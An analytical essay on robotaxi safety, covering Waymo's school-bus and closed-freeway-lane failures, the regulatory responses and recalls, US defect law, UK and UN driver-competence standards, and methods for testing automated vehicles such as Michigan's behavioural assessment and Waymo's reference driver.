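The best denominator would be the number of stopped buses each group meets. NHTSA asked Waymo in its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) how many times each of its vehicles had encountered one, but the answer is not public. Waymo has said only that its cars handle "thousands of school bus encounters weekly" nationwide. If that means 2,000 to 9,000, and Austin's 200 cars accounted for a tenth of them, those cars met 200 to 900 buses a week. At 1.5 violations a week, they committed one violation in about every 130 to 600 encounters. There is no matching figure for human drivers because the district counts only those who pass a stopped bus.

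Based on the per-mile figure, Waymo's cars would match human drivers only if they met stopped school buses about three times as often per mile. They might meet them somewhat more often, because they spend more of their time on city streets inside the district. But they also drive at night and at weekends, when school buses aren't running, whereas many people commute just as children are travelling to school. Waymo's cars were therefore probably worse than human drivers over this period, but by much less than the per-vehicle figures suggest.

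Waymo's cars also seem to have improved. On the same assumptions, their rate per mile was three to four times the human rate before the fix, and about equal to it from then until late March. If Waymo has really had no citations since, its cars may now do better than human drivers in Austin. With School Transportation News' fleet sizes, however, Waymo's rate after the fix would still have been about six times the human rate.

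Koopman also argues that people learn from being caught. An assistant chief of the district's police said that about 98% of drivers cited in the first semester did not get a second citation. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because if about 1% of all cars get a citation in a semester, only about 1% of cited drivers would get another by chance, even if they had learned nothing from the first. The repeat rate of about 2% is no lower than that, although cited drivers may meet more buses than most people do.

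The district's totals don't clearly show learning either. Hafezizadeh compared 10,000 to 12,000 violations a year before the current camera programme with a little over 7,000 now, but the 7,000 came from only about half a school year.

Repeated violations count more heavily against Waymo because it can update every car within two weeks. In Austin, the violations continued for at least four months after the November update.

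### The district's request and Waymo's answer

In its letter of 20 November, Austin ISD demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3:00 to 7:00 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Waymo refused, and the district's police chief, Wayne Sneed, said the company "did not agree with our risk assessment", according to WSMV's *Self-driving Waymo vehicles repeatedly passed stopped school buses, officials say* (2025). NHTSA asked Waymo on 24 November whether it would stop during those hours, and in December Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo would not.

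The district's letter asked Waymo to stop operating for more than eight hours a day, including both rush hours. Cummings told The Verge that Waymo would have had to give up far less, only about 45 minutes each morning and afternoon.

Waymo had less expensive options, however. Koopman suggested that it put safety drivers in the cars when they operated near school buses, avoid bus stops at their scheduled times, or treat every stopped school bus as if it were loading. The district publishes its stops and has had a bus-tracking app since 2016. These measures would have taken Waymo some time and been less convenient, but they would have protected children while the engineers worked on the fault.

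In a statement that appears in Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, Waymo responded to the complaints by first saying that its vehicles have "12x fewer crashes involving injuries to pedestrians" than human benchmarks. It then said it was "invested in demonstrating" better driving around school buses than people do. Koopman points out that this describes an aim, although a reader could easily mistake it for a result.

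The district had asked whether Waymo's cars would stop for its buses, and the company replied with a figure for how rarely they injure pedestrians anywhere. That figure is sound, and is equivalent to the 92% reduction that Waymo reports across all its cities. But the cars meet stopped school buses too rarely for failures there to show up in it.

The statistic does bear on the narrower question of how likely a passing car is to hit a child. Waymo made that argument in its recall filing, noting that the cars' systems for detecting and avoiding people kept working as the cars passed a bus. A car that reacts quickly is less dangerous than an inattentive driver making the same mistake, but it may still not stop in time. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo in Santa Monica braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph but still hit a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school. The child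 had minor injuries, and no school bus seems to have been involved.

Waymo could have made a stronger case by citing the overall risk. NHTSA attributes 61 deaths between 2000 and 2023 to vehicles illegally passing school buses. If drivers made about 42 million illegal passes in each of those years, roughly one pass in 16 million was fatal. Even if the risk on Austin's streets is much higher, 26 violations would add very little to the expected number of deaths.

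The district's case does not depend on that number being large, because children cross in front of a stopped school bus expecting traffic to stop. The danger is greatest when a vehicle passes while they are in the road, as a Waymo did in November. Waymo could answer the district directly by publishing how many stopped school buses its cars meet and how many they pass illegally, for each software version. In December 2025, NHTSA asked for the records needed to calculate these figures.

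## Other recurring failures and what regulators did about them

Waymo's cars have also repeatedly driven into freeway lanes closed for construction. None of these incidents caused a collision either, but they led California's DMV to take the cars off the state's freeways, a stronger response than any regulator made to the school-bus violations.

### Closed freeway lanes

The first cases Waymo reported of its cars entering construction zones were in Phoenix. One car drove past ramp closure signs into a planned construction zone on 11 April 2026, and five more did the same on 19 April, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Waymo restricted its freeway driving until it had improved how the cars detect and respond to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into active construction. Waymo restricted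 freeway driving again, and in June it recalled 3,871 vehicles.

The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* describes cars driving past closure signs, cones and flashing lights, and a passenger who expected to die. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that a San Francisco couple's Waymo sped through a construction zone in May while police chased it.

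Waymo told NHTSA that the cars had failed to recognise the construction zones, had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. For instance, a car might use a closed lane to get around something in its own lane. The school-bus fault also involved wrong priorities, since the cars prioritised clearing the way over staying stopped. The June software gave construction zones higher priority, recognised them better, and slowed a car that might be in one. Waymo began letting cars back onto freeways on 25 June and had updated all of them by 29 June. In late July, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) still described the return as just beginning.

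The entries resumed in the autumn, and Rivers reports eight between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November Waymo released another update meant to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. Three days later, three cars drove into an active closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco.

By then Waymo had tried three remedies, and more entries had followed each one. It reported 13 entries in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. Waymo doesn't publish its freeway mileage, so we can't tell whether the rate per mile fell, but the counts give little sign that the June software solved the problem.

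Of the 24 entries, 15 happened on three days. Such clustering is expected of cars that share software, but it also suggests Waymo could not turn the other cars back quickly once the first had gone in. The June remedy included more remote assistance for cars that entered a construction zone, but three cars still entered the same closure in November.

Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from any of these entries. Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones* reports this for the first 13, and Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) for the rest. But 24 entries are too few to show that the next one would be safe. If each entry has a probability *p* of ending in a collision, the chance of no collisions in 24 is (1 − *p*)²⁴, which is 5% when *p* is 0.12, so the record is compatible with a collision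 in as many as one entry in eight. The true uncertainty is larger because many of the entries happened together under similar conditions.

Waymo's published crash comparison could not have revealed this problem because it covers only surface streets. Including freeways would not have helped much, since these entries caused no crashes. Yet Waymo responded to the recalls partly by saying that its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Good evidence supports that claim for surface streets, but it doesn't show whether a car will stay out of a lane where people are working on foot beside fast traffic.

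### The freeway order and the November recalls

The day after the Highway 101 entries, a Waymo on Interstate 280 in San Francisco briefly drove onto the shoulder as it tried to pass a police traffic break, but the officers blocked it. In a traffic break, one or more patrol cars weave slowly across all the lanes with their lights on, holding traffic back so that crews can clear debris or deal with a crash ahead.

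In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan writes about first encountering a traffic break and not knowing what it was, but slowing down and staying behind the police anyway. Hogan thinks such situations are the hard part of driving for robotaxis, because they depend on reading other people's intentions and no road sign covers them. Passing a traffic break is also dangerous, and the car's skill at avoiding obstacles only partly offsets the danger. The people working ahead believe the road is empty, so they may not be watching for a car.

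The DMV's order took effect on 11 November. According to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026), it applies to Waymo's permits for deployment and driverless testing. Jonathan Groveman, a DMV spokesperson, told KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* that the cars' "recurring incursions" into active construction zones made driverless freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety". He added that the latest incidents came after earlier restrictions and corrective actions in response to the May entries.

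The DMV said it imposed the restriction because the cars kept making the same mistake, people were working where they made it, and Waymo's earlier corrections had not stopped it. The DMV did not cite a crash or a crash rate. The restriction will stay until Waymo shows the DMV that it has corrected the problem, but Waymo can still test on freeways with a trained specialist in the car.

When the order became public on 17 November, Waymo also paused freeway driving outside California to "evaluate our performance", it told Paoletto. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the company had offered freeway rides in five areas. The DMV has no authority over three of them, Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

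The ban may make some trips less safe. A Waymo that can't use the freeway takes a longer route on surface streets, which have more crashes per mile, and some passengers will switch to human drivers. Without a published crash rate for Waymo's freeway driving, nobody outside the company can estimate the size of this effect. The order is at least narrow, since it bans the cars only from the roads where they kept failing and still allows them on surface streets, where their crash record is good.

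On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles with its fifth- and sixth-generation systems. One concerns closed freeway lanes. Waymo had no software fix ready, so it has stopped the cars from using freeways for now.

The other recall concerns intersections where a police officer or another emergency worker directs traffic by hand, and it did follow a collision. A Waymo had followed an officer's directions, but then something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. A human driver who lost sight of the officer would probably remember the last instruction and wait. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November, almost two weeks before it filed the recall.

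### Cars that keep moving after a collision

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked but ran over her. Its software did not detect that she was pinned underneath, so the car began to pull over and dragged her 20 feet. Cruise then left the dragging out of its crash report. The company lost its permit, its chief executive resigned, and General Motors eventually shut it down.

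Aleksandar Bauranov argues in *A Crash Course for Robotaxis* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) that the rest of the industry failed to learn from the Cruise dragging. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in November 2023 to change how they behaved after a collision, but the recall applied only to Cruise. Eight months after the dragging, a Waymo hit a metal barrier while turning and tried to pull over. The barrier had hooked onto the car, which pushed it along and scraped five parked vehicles before stopping. Waymo later recalled 1,212 vehicles over a fault that could make them hit barriers, not over what they do after a collision (NHTSA, *Software May Cause Vehicle to Hit Roadway Barrier*, 2025).

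Pulling over is often the right response to a minor collision, because a car stopped in a live lane may be hit by other drivers or delay an ambulance. But it is wrong when the car has caught a person or an object. The software therefore needs to identify what the car has hit before moving it, and in both cases it apparently failed to.

Bauranov reports that NHTSA's database contains further cases, from the two years after the Cruise crash, of robotaxis that kept moving after they hit cyclists, pedestrians and pets. The essay gives no count and doesn't compare these cases with those in which the car stopped properly. The cases are good evidence that the behaviour recurs, but not that it is common or becoming more common.

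Bauranov's remedy comes from aviation. After Air France Flight 447 crashed in 2009, investigators found that ice had disrupted its speed sensors and that the pilots had then held the plane in a stall. Airlines worldwide had to train their pilots for high-altitude stalls, Airbus replaced the speed sensors on all its A330 and A340 planes, and other manufacturers tested theirs in icy conditions.

For robotaxis, Bauranov proposes that NHTSA first create common categories for incidents, so that it can recognise the same failure at different companies. When one company's cars showed a dangerous behaviour, NHTSA could then order every company to test for it, correct it if necessary, and prove by a deadline that it had done so. NHTSA would specify the behaviour, and the companies would decide how to change their software. Companies would also have to report emergency braking, remote interventions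 and sensor failures as well as crashes, and independent investigators would publish their findings on a few serious incidents. Operators would have a confidential way to report near misses, like the one NASA has run for aviation since 1976.

Such orders face several obstacles. Congress would have to give NHTSA the power to issue them, and the agency lost a quarter of its staff in 2025. One principle of its current policy on automated vehicles is to remove unnecessary regulatory barriers. The companies also disagree with each other. Bauranov counts Waymo and the truck developer Aurora among those that see public trust as a limit on their growth, while Tesla resists standard reporting and outside oversight.

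A technical objection is that planes of the same model share parts, whereas robotaxi companies write different software, so a fault in Waymo's code may not exist in Zoox's. Bauranov's plan partly answers this by having each company test for the same faulty behaviour. For example, any driverless car might fail to notice a person underneath it, as Cruise's did, and the same test can be used whatever the software.

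Sharing lessons between companies would do less to prevent repeated failures within one company. By Bauranov's own figures, Waymo provides more than 95% of US robotaxi rides. Its cars entered closed freeway lanes in April, May, October and November, when its engineers already knew about the fault. An independent investigation might have found why the June software failed, but a warning from another company would probably have added little.

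### Floods, emergency scenes and a power cut

Flooded roads led to a recall after far fewer incidents. On 4 April 2026, an unoccupied Waymo had to be pulled out of high water in San Antonio, according to Traffic Technology Today. On 20 April, another unoccupied Waymo detected water that might be too deep to cross on a road with a 40 mph speed limit. It slowed down but drove on instead of stopping, as Waymo explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

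Waymo responded the same day by keeping its cars off faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding, and four days later it decided to issue a recall. It was still developing a permanent fix when it filed the recall. As with freeways, Waymo reduced the risk by limiting the conditions in which its cars drove before it had improved their driving.

San Francisco's fire department recorded 55 incidents between January and early August 2023 in which driverless cars interfered with its work, for example by stopping in front of a fire engine or driving into an active scene. Later that August, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the DMV had Cruise halve its fleet while the agency investigated. The fire department's count is not a rate, and firefighters may have reported robotaxis more readily than human drivers who got in the way. But a delay at a fire can lead to a death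 even if the robotaxi hits no one, and Waymo's crash comparison would not count it.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco left about 130,000 homes and businesses without electricity and traffic lights dark across much of the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm before they cross. Waymo said that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that requests came in faster than its staff could answer them. Many cars stood waiting at intersections at once, adding to the congestion, and Waymo suspended its service.

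The power cut shows that a success rate from ordinary days may not predict how well a fleet works when many cars need help at once. Suppose one in 50 crossings of a dark signal needs an assistant for a minute. On a normal day a fleet might meet a few dark signals, and one assistant could easily handle the requests. If the fleet makes 3,000 such crossings in an hour, it needs 60 minutes of help, so one assistant would have no slack and a queue would form whenever several requests arrived together. The system would then work much worse, even though each car was as capable as before. Waymo said it would give its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross with less hesitation.

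### Patterns at other operators

In December 2025, Zoox recalled 332 vehicles after finding 62 instances since late August in which its driverless cars had crossed the centre line near an intersection or stopped in front of oncoming traffic. None caused a collision. Zoox found most of these cases by searching its own records, which shows that an operator can find many failures that no outsider has reported.

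There is much less evidence about Tesla's driverless taxis. In September 2026 someone petitioned NHTSA to investigate whether they exceed the speed limit in active school zones, citing three social media videos. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) estimates that about 1,000 vehicles are affected and lists no crashes. The agency opened its review on 9 October, but only to decide whether to grant the petition. The videos justify asking Tesla for speed records from school zones, but they cannot show how often its cars speed there.

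In October 2025 NHTSA began a larger federal inquiry into traffic violations by cars using Full Self-Driving (Supervised), Tesla's Level 2 driver-assistance software. The violations included running red lights and changing lanes into oncoming traffic. The inquiry covered 2.88 million vehicles, according to *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), a Xinhua report on Sina Auto. NHTSA had 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. In six of the crashes, the car entered an intersection on a red light and hit another vehicle. By December 2025, NHTSA had identified about 80 violations.

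NHTSA opened the inquiry as a preliminary evaluation, the first formal stage of a defect investigation. It can close such an inquiry or examine the vehicles in more depth before deciding whether to seek a recall. NHTSA also planned to look at how the software behaves at railway crossings.

These reports cannot be compared directly with those about driverless cars. If a Tesla starts to run a red light and its driver brakes in time, there may be no report, so the reports probably miss most of the software's mistakes. When the car does crash, the software and the driver have both failed. In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, Hill and Parkinson (2026) found three more deaths in federal records of crashes in which Tesla's driver-assistance software was reportedly on. The public versions of those records are redacted, so it is hard to tell what the software did and what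 the driver did.

### What US law treats as a defect

The duty to recall a defective product comes from the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966. The Act defines a defect broadly, to include any defect in performance, construction, a component or a material. It defines motor vehicle safety as performance that protects the public against "unreasonable risk" of accidents, and of death or injury when accidents happen.

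Neither definition requires a crash to have happened. A maker can ask NHTSA to excuse a defect that is inconsequential to safety, but the Act has no exemption for a defective product that is safer overall than the alternatives.

The federal government's lawsuits against General Motors in the 1970s established how much evidence is needed to prove a defect. After wheels broke on GM pickup trucks, GM blamed owners for overloading the trucks. In 1975, the federal appeals court in Washington held that a vehicle is defective if it has a significant number of failures in normal operation, including use that is careless but foreseeable. A significant number only has to be more than trivial, and it depends on how often the part fails, how often comparable parts fail, and how much the part matters to safety. The government did not have to explain why the wheels broke, because a record of failures could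 be enough.

Two cases from 1977 dealt with unreasonable risk. One concerned a steering part, the pitman arm, that could snap on 1959 and 1960 Cadillacs. GM argued that the danger was small because the part usually broke at low speed, as when someone was parking. The other concerned carburettors that caused engine fires in some Chevrolets and Buicks. In both cases the court sided with the government on the question of risk, taking the common-sense view that a sudden loss of steering or an engine fire is an unreasonable risk. In the carburettor case it added that the Act is meant to prevent injuries from known defects before they occur.

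Under this reasoning, a Cadillac with a steering arm that may snap is defective even if Cadillacs crash less often than other cars. Similarly, a fault that sends Waymo's cars into closed lanes would still be a defect despite the company's 82% reduction in injury crashes. Most of Waymo's recent recalls have concerned faults that had not yet caused a collision.

| Recall filed | Vehicles | Fault | Events behind it | Remedy at first |
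|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Passing stopped school buses | 12 citations, no collisions | Software, already installed |
| April 2026 | 3,791 | Driving into floodwater on faster roads | An empty car on 20 April | Limits on where and when cars drive |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Entering freeway construction zones | 13 entries, no collisions | No freeway driving until new software was ready |
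| November 2026 | 4,488 | Entering closed freeway lanes | 11 entries, no collisions | No freeway driving |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Mishandling manual traffic control | One collision | Software, already installed |

Failure rates can matter in law, because the 1975 test allows a court to consider how often comparable products fail. Waymo could argue that human drivers enter closed lanes more often per mile than its cars do, but it would need figures on closed lanes, which its overall crash rate doesn't provide. A court might also reject the comparison with human drivers, since they aren't products. Waymo issued these recalls without going to court, so they don't show how judges would apply a test for wheels and steering arms to a computer's driving decisions.

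The law is less well suited to a fleet that crashes often for no identifiable reason. Under the 1975 ruling, NHTSA doesn't have to find the cause of a failure, so it could try to treat the whole ADS as the defective part and the fleet's crashes as the failures. But unlike a broken wheel, a crash isn't always a failure, because the car may have been driving correctly. NHTSA would have to show that the fleet crashed more than it should, and for that it would need mileage data, which its standing order doesn't require companies to report.

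Even if NHTSA proved its case, the remedy would be hard to apply. The Act requires the maker to repair the product, replace it or refund the price. Nobody could specify the repair if the crashes had nothing in common, and a refund would serve no purpose when the company owns the cars. Such a fleet might therefore avoid a recall even if it was more dangerous than one with an obvious fault.

A state permit can fill part of this gap. California's rules allow the DMV to suspend a permit if the vehicles' performance shows they are not safe for the public, and the DMV relied on this power when it suspended Cruise. The DMV would not have to identify a specific defect first, so a high crash rate could be enough. In a state that requires no such permit, the fleet could stay on the road until someone found a specific defect that warranted a recall.

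## Testing whether a vehicle drives competently

Recalls and permit suspensions come after a fault has appeared on public roads. Learner drivers, however, must pass a test before driving alone, and the examiner judges how they drive rather than waiting for a crash record. Governments, researchers and companies are trying to test automated vehicles in a similar way. They have to decide how well a vehicle should drive, then find situations that show whether it meets that standard.

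### The careful and competent driver

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the government to write a statement of safety principles for judging whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. The principles must be designed to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and Britain's roads safer than they would be without those vehicles.

A careful and competent driver is better than an average one, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted. Britain's Law Commissions, which advise on law reform, considered two other standards: a human driver who never causes an accident, and a vehicle that is safer overall than the average driver. Everyone who responded to them wanted automated vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but disagreed about the rest.

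The draft principles in the UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026) require vehicles to match a careful and competent driver, although the Act would allow a higher standard. The government argued that nobody had defined a measurable higher standard, and that demanding one would delay vehicles that could make the roads safer.

The government also decided against a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. British trials are too small to show whether a vehicle meets such a target, and crash figures are available only once the vehicle is on the road. The ten draft principles instead describe how a vehicle should behave. For example, it should obey temporary restrictions such as roadworks, anticipate hazards, take particular care around children, and respond safely to instructions from emergency services. A vehicle that repeatedly drove into closed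 lanes would not meet these principles, even if it had a low crash rate.

The government expects roads to become safer overall if vehicles behave like careful and competent drivers. This is plausible, but a vehicle that brakes slightly late in many ordinary situations might satisfy an examiner and still crash more often than people do. The Act offers some protection by also requiring the government to monitor the whole fleet and report on its safety every year.

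Britain's driving-test agency has helped adapt its examiners' assessment framework for automated vehicles. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a stricter definition of a careful and competent driver for automated lane-keeping systems, under which the driver must be good enough to start training as a driving examiner.

The British standard does not apply yet. The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, according to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, and both Houses of Parliament must approve the statement before the government can authorise any vehicle under the Act. The UK government's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence* gives the second half of 2027 as the target for the detailed regulations.

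A new UN regulation has nearly the same wording, calling for safety "at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful human driver". The UN's vehicle forum approved it in June 2026, but a notice dated 30 July gives governments six months to object (United Nations, 2026). The regulation will fail if more than a fifth of the countries in the underlying agreement object.

GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises proposed guidance that would require manufacturers to explain how they define a competent and careful driver. They could describe the driver's behaviour or compare the vehicle with a model of a human driver. The guidance does not recommend one approach over the other.

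### Two tests from Michigan

Engineers at the University of Michigan have developed a driving test that outsiders can run without knowing how a vehicle's software works. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) describes its two halves. The behavioural competency test puts the vehicle through set situations, much like a driving licence test. The driving intelligence test places it in simulated traffic and estimates how often it would crash.

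Cut-ins, in which another car moves into the lane just ahead, show how the team chooses set situations. The team defines each case by the distance between the cars and the difference in their speeds when the other car starts to move over. It used 11,701 recorded cut-ins to find which combinations occur on real roads. It then calculated how hard the automated vehicle would have to brake in each case to avoid a collision, and compared this with how hard human drivers braked in the recordings.

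The team leaves out cases that need almost no braking and cases in which a collision is unavoidable. It divides the rest into low, medium and high risk. A high-risk cut-in needs braking as hard as the hardest 1% in the recordings. The team treats each passed test as evidence about similar cases, but it applies a high-risk pass to a narrower range of cases, so it needs more high-risk tests.

The team adds cases until passing all of them would give 95% confidence that the vehicle can avoid a collision across the whole range. That figure depends on the team's strong assumption that the vehicle would not fail in any case close to one it had passed.

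The vehicle drives each case three times. A collision in any run fails that case, the competency it belongs to, and the whole test. The pass mark is zero collisions rather than a human driver's score, so failing does not prove that a careful person would have done better.

In the driving intelligence test, the vehicle drives laps of a simulated town among simulated human drivers who sometimes make mistakes, such as failing to notice a nearby car. The team adjusted the mistakes until the simulated drivers had 2.93 crashes per million miles, close to Michigan's real rate of 3.00.

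At that rate, a vehicle as safe as a human driver would have 100 crashes in about 33 million simulated miles. The team saves time with importance sampling, making dangerous events more frequent and then correcting the results for the higher frequency.

Suppose another driver cuts in dangerously on one lap in 10,000, and the vehicle crashes in a tenth of those cut-ins. Its true crash rate is one per 100,000 laps, so 10,000 ordinary laps would probably include no crash. If the simulator instead stages the cut-in on half of all laps, 10,000 laps would include 5,000 cut-ins and about 500 crashes. Because the cut-in happens 5,000 times as often as it would on ordinary laps, each crash counts as only 1/5,000 of a crash. The corrected total is 500 ÷ 5,000 = 0.1 crashes in 10,000 laps, or one per 100,000, which matches the true rate.

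More generally, if *p* is the probability of a lap's events in normal traffic and *q* is their probability in the altered traffic, then:

crash rate per lap ≈ (sum of *p* ÷ *q* for every lap that ends in a crash) ÷ (number of laps)

The estimate is unbiased as long as every event that could cause a crash still has some chance of happening in the altered traffic. At each moment, the software estimates which nearby vehicle is most likely to cause a crash, based on how often human drivers make each manoeuvre and how dangerous it would be. It then makes that vehicle's dangerous manoeuvres more likely and leaves the rest of the traffic unchanged.

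However, the correction recovers the crash rate only for the simulated traffic. If real drivers cut in twice as often as the simulated ones, the test's estimate of the vehicle's crash rate from cut-ins will be about half the true rate.

### How Autoware did

The team tried both tests on Autoware.Universe, open-source driving software that many researchers use. Liu and colleagues report the results in a companion paper, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026). Autoware passed 6 of the 14 competencies. It could handle cut-ins, follow another car, respond to a vehicle straying over from the next lane, wait for pedestrians at a crosswalk, pass a stopped vehicle partly blocking its lane, and obey traffic lights. The table shows the eight it failed.

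| Situation | Cases | Runs ending in a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk | 33 | 79% |
| Oncoming vehicle straying into the lane | 51 | 71% |
| Another vehicle turning left | 99 | 56% |
| Another vehicle merging into a roundabout | 74 | 46% |
| Turning right | 37 | 32% |
| Merging into a roundabout | 40 | 7% |
| Another vehicle turning right | 72 | 3% |
| Turning left across oncoming traffic | 91 | 3% |

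The test is strict enough that Autoware failed at turning left across traffic because of about 7 collisions in 273 runs. The team also graded how cautiously Autoware drove, and found that it over-reacted in about four-fifths of the runs in which another vehicle cut in. Over-reacting still counted as a pass, even though it raises the risk of being hit from behind.

Autoware drove about 3,500 laps in the driving intelligence test, with an estimated crash rate of one every 332 miles. Human drivers in Michigan crash about once every 333,000 miles, so Autoware's estimated rate was about 1,000 times as high.

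That rate shows that Autoware is nowhere near ready for public roads, but a developer would need the competency results to see which skills it lacks. These results cannot be used to estimate a crash rate, because the team chose the cases for their difficulty rather than how often they happen. Hitting pedestrians in 79% of the runs does not imply that the same share of pedestrians would be hit crossing a real street.

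The simulated traffic also revealed faults that nobody had designed a test case to find. When another car edged into a small roundabout, Autoware sometimes tried to plan a new path and got stuck. This happened only when the two cars were in particular positions, which casts doubt on the assumption that a system that passes one case will also pass very similar ones. Autoware's developers fixed the fault after the team reported it.

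In another example, Autoware stopped in the middle of an intersection because it expected a car facing a red light to drive through. Neither fault was itself a crash, so a developer who looked only at the crash rate could have missed both. A third fault, which did cause crashes, was that Autoware kept going when it had the right of way, even when a driver entering a roundabout was clearly not going to stop.

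The trial left out a lot of what driving involves. The team told Autoware exactly where the other road users were, so the trial tested its decisions but not its perception. Only the traffic-light competency tested obedience to a traffic rule. None of the 14 competencies covered stopping for a school bus, a skill that Waymo's cars lacked in service.

Autoware also crashed so often that ordinary simulation could have measured its crash rate. The trial therefore didn't show how well importance sampling works where it is most needed, for vehicles that crash as rarely as human drivers.

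The team also tested a Tesla Model 3 with Full Self-Driving on a real track, using a dummy car and a dummy child on low robotic platforms. The Tesla passed all ten cases, five for each of two competencies. A system that fails a quarter of such cases would still pass ten in a row about 6% of the time, so the result is only weak evidence of the Tesla's skill. The team ran these tests to show that its method works with real vehicles.

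### Waymo's attentive driver

Waymo tests its vehicles against a reference driver, a model of how an attentive human would react, rather than requiring zero collisions. The modelled driver is sober and always has their eyes on the danger, which no real driver manages all the time.

*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes a modelled driver whose reaction time depends on how suddenly the danger develops, based on data from human drivers who were watching the road. Waymo calculates what would happen if the modelled driver braked, swerved left or swerved right, and keeps the best outcome, whereas a real driver would have to choose without knowing which was best.

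Waymo runs its software and the modelled driver through the same simulated conflicts, each started by another road user. It builds many of them from sensor recordings made on a test track, where mannequins replace pedestrians when the situation is too dangerous for people. In each group of similar conflicts, such as those with vehicles cutting across from the side, the software must have no more collisions and no more events likely to cause serious injury than the modelled driver. The modelled driver reacts faster in conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists, so the software has to do better in those to pass.

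Waymo compares results by group so that good performance with cars cannot hide poor performance with cyclists. It does not require its software to beat the modelled driver in every case, a requirement that Kusano and colleagues consider impractical. A fault confined to one narrow situation could therefore go unnoticed in a group's results, as it could in a crash rate.

To check that the modelled driver sets a high standard, Waymo researchers placed it in reconstructions of real fatal crashes, in the role of the driver responding to someone else's mistake. It reduced the risk of serious injury by 84%. In the same role, Waymo's software avoided 82% of the Chandler crashes, but the two results can't be compared directly because one is a reduction in injury risk and the other is a share of crashes avoided.

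Testing a substitute driver on reconstructed fatal crashes also favours the substitute, because every one of those events ended in a death with the real driver. Human drivers get through many other dangerous moments without a death, and the reconstructions cannot show whether the model or the software would have handled those moments equally well.

### The collision in Santa Monica

A reference driver can show whether a car reacted well to a danger, but not whether it should have been driving more slowly beforehand. This distinction matters in the Santa Monica collision of January 2026, for which NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives the preliminary facts.

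At about 8:30 a.m., an empty Waymo had just dropped off a passenger outside an elementary school. It turned onto a street where five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last vehicle and ran into the road between it and the Chevrolet Suburban ahead of it. The NTSB places the Suburban in the queue, though earlier accounts described it as double-parked. The Waymo, travelling at 17 mph, braked but hit her.

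Waymo said that its car had slowed to under 6 mph when it hit her, and that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph, according to its model. The NTSB's preliminary account gives no impact speed. If Waymo's figures are right, the car's quick reaction made a big difference, because a moving car's energy rises with the square of its speed and would have been more than five times as high at 14 mph.

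But Waymo's comparison starts when the danger appears, and the modelled driver is already travelling at the Waymo's speed. It can show who would have braked sooner, but not whether a careful driver would have been doing 17 mph beside a line of cars dropping children off at school.

A rough calculation shows that the Waymo would have stopped before reaching the girl if it had approached at 15 mph instead of 17 mph, assuming she appeared at the same distance and the car braked as hard. Under steady braking, the square of a car's speed falls by the same amount over every foot it travels. The Waymo slowed from 17 mph to 6 mph before the impact, which reduced the square of its speed by 17² − 6² = 253. Stopping from 15 mph requires a reduction of only 15² = 225.

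The modelled human's braking reduced the square of the car's speed by only 17² − 14² = 93, enough to stop a car travelling at just under 10 mph. The human could probably have stopped from a somewhat higher speed, because a slower car covers less ground before its driver brakes, which leaves more room to stop. These results are approximate because real braking is not perfectly steady and Waymo's speeds are rounded.

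The collision happened in a 25 mph zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone. The Waymo was driving well below the 25 mph limit, but it would probably have stopped in time if it had been driving at 15 mph.

NHTSA is investigating whether the car was cautious enough near a school at drop-off time, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press article *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school*. It is also examining how Waymo's cars are meant to behave around schools and what this one did after the impact. The NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it published its preliminary findings in March.

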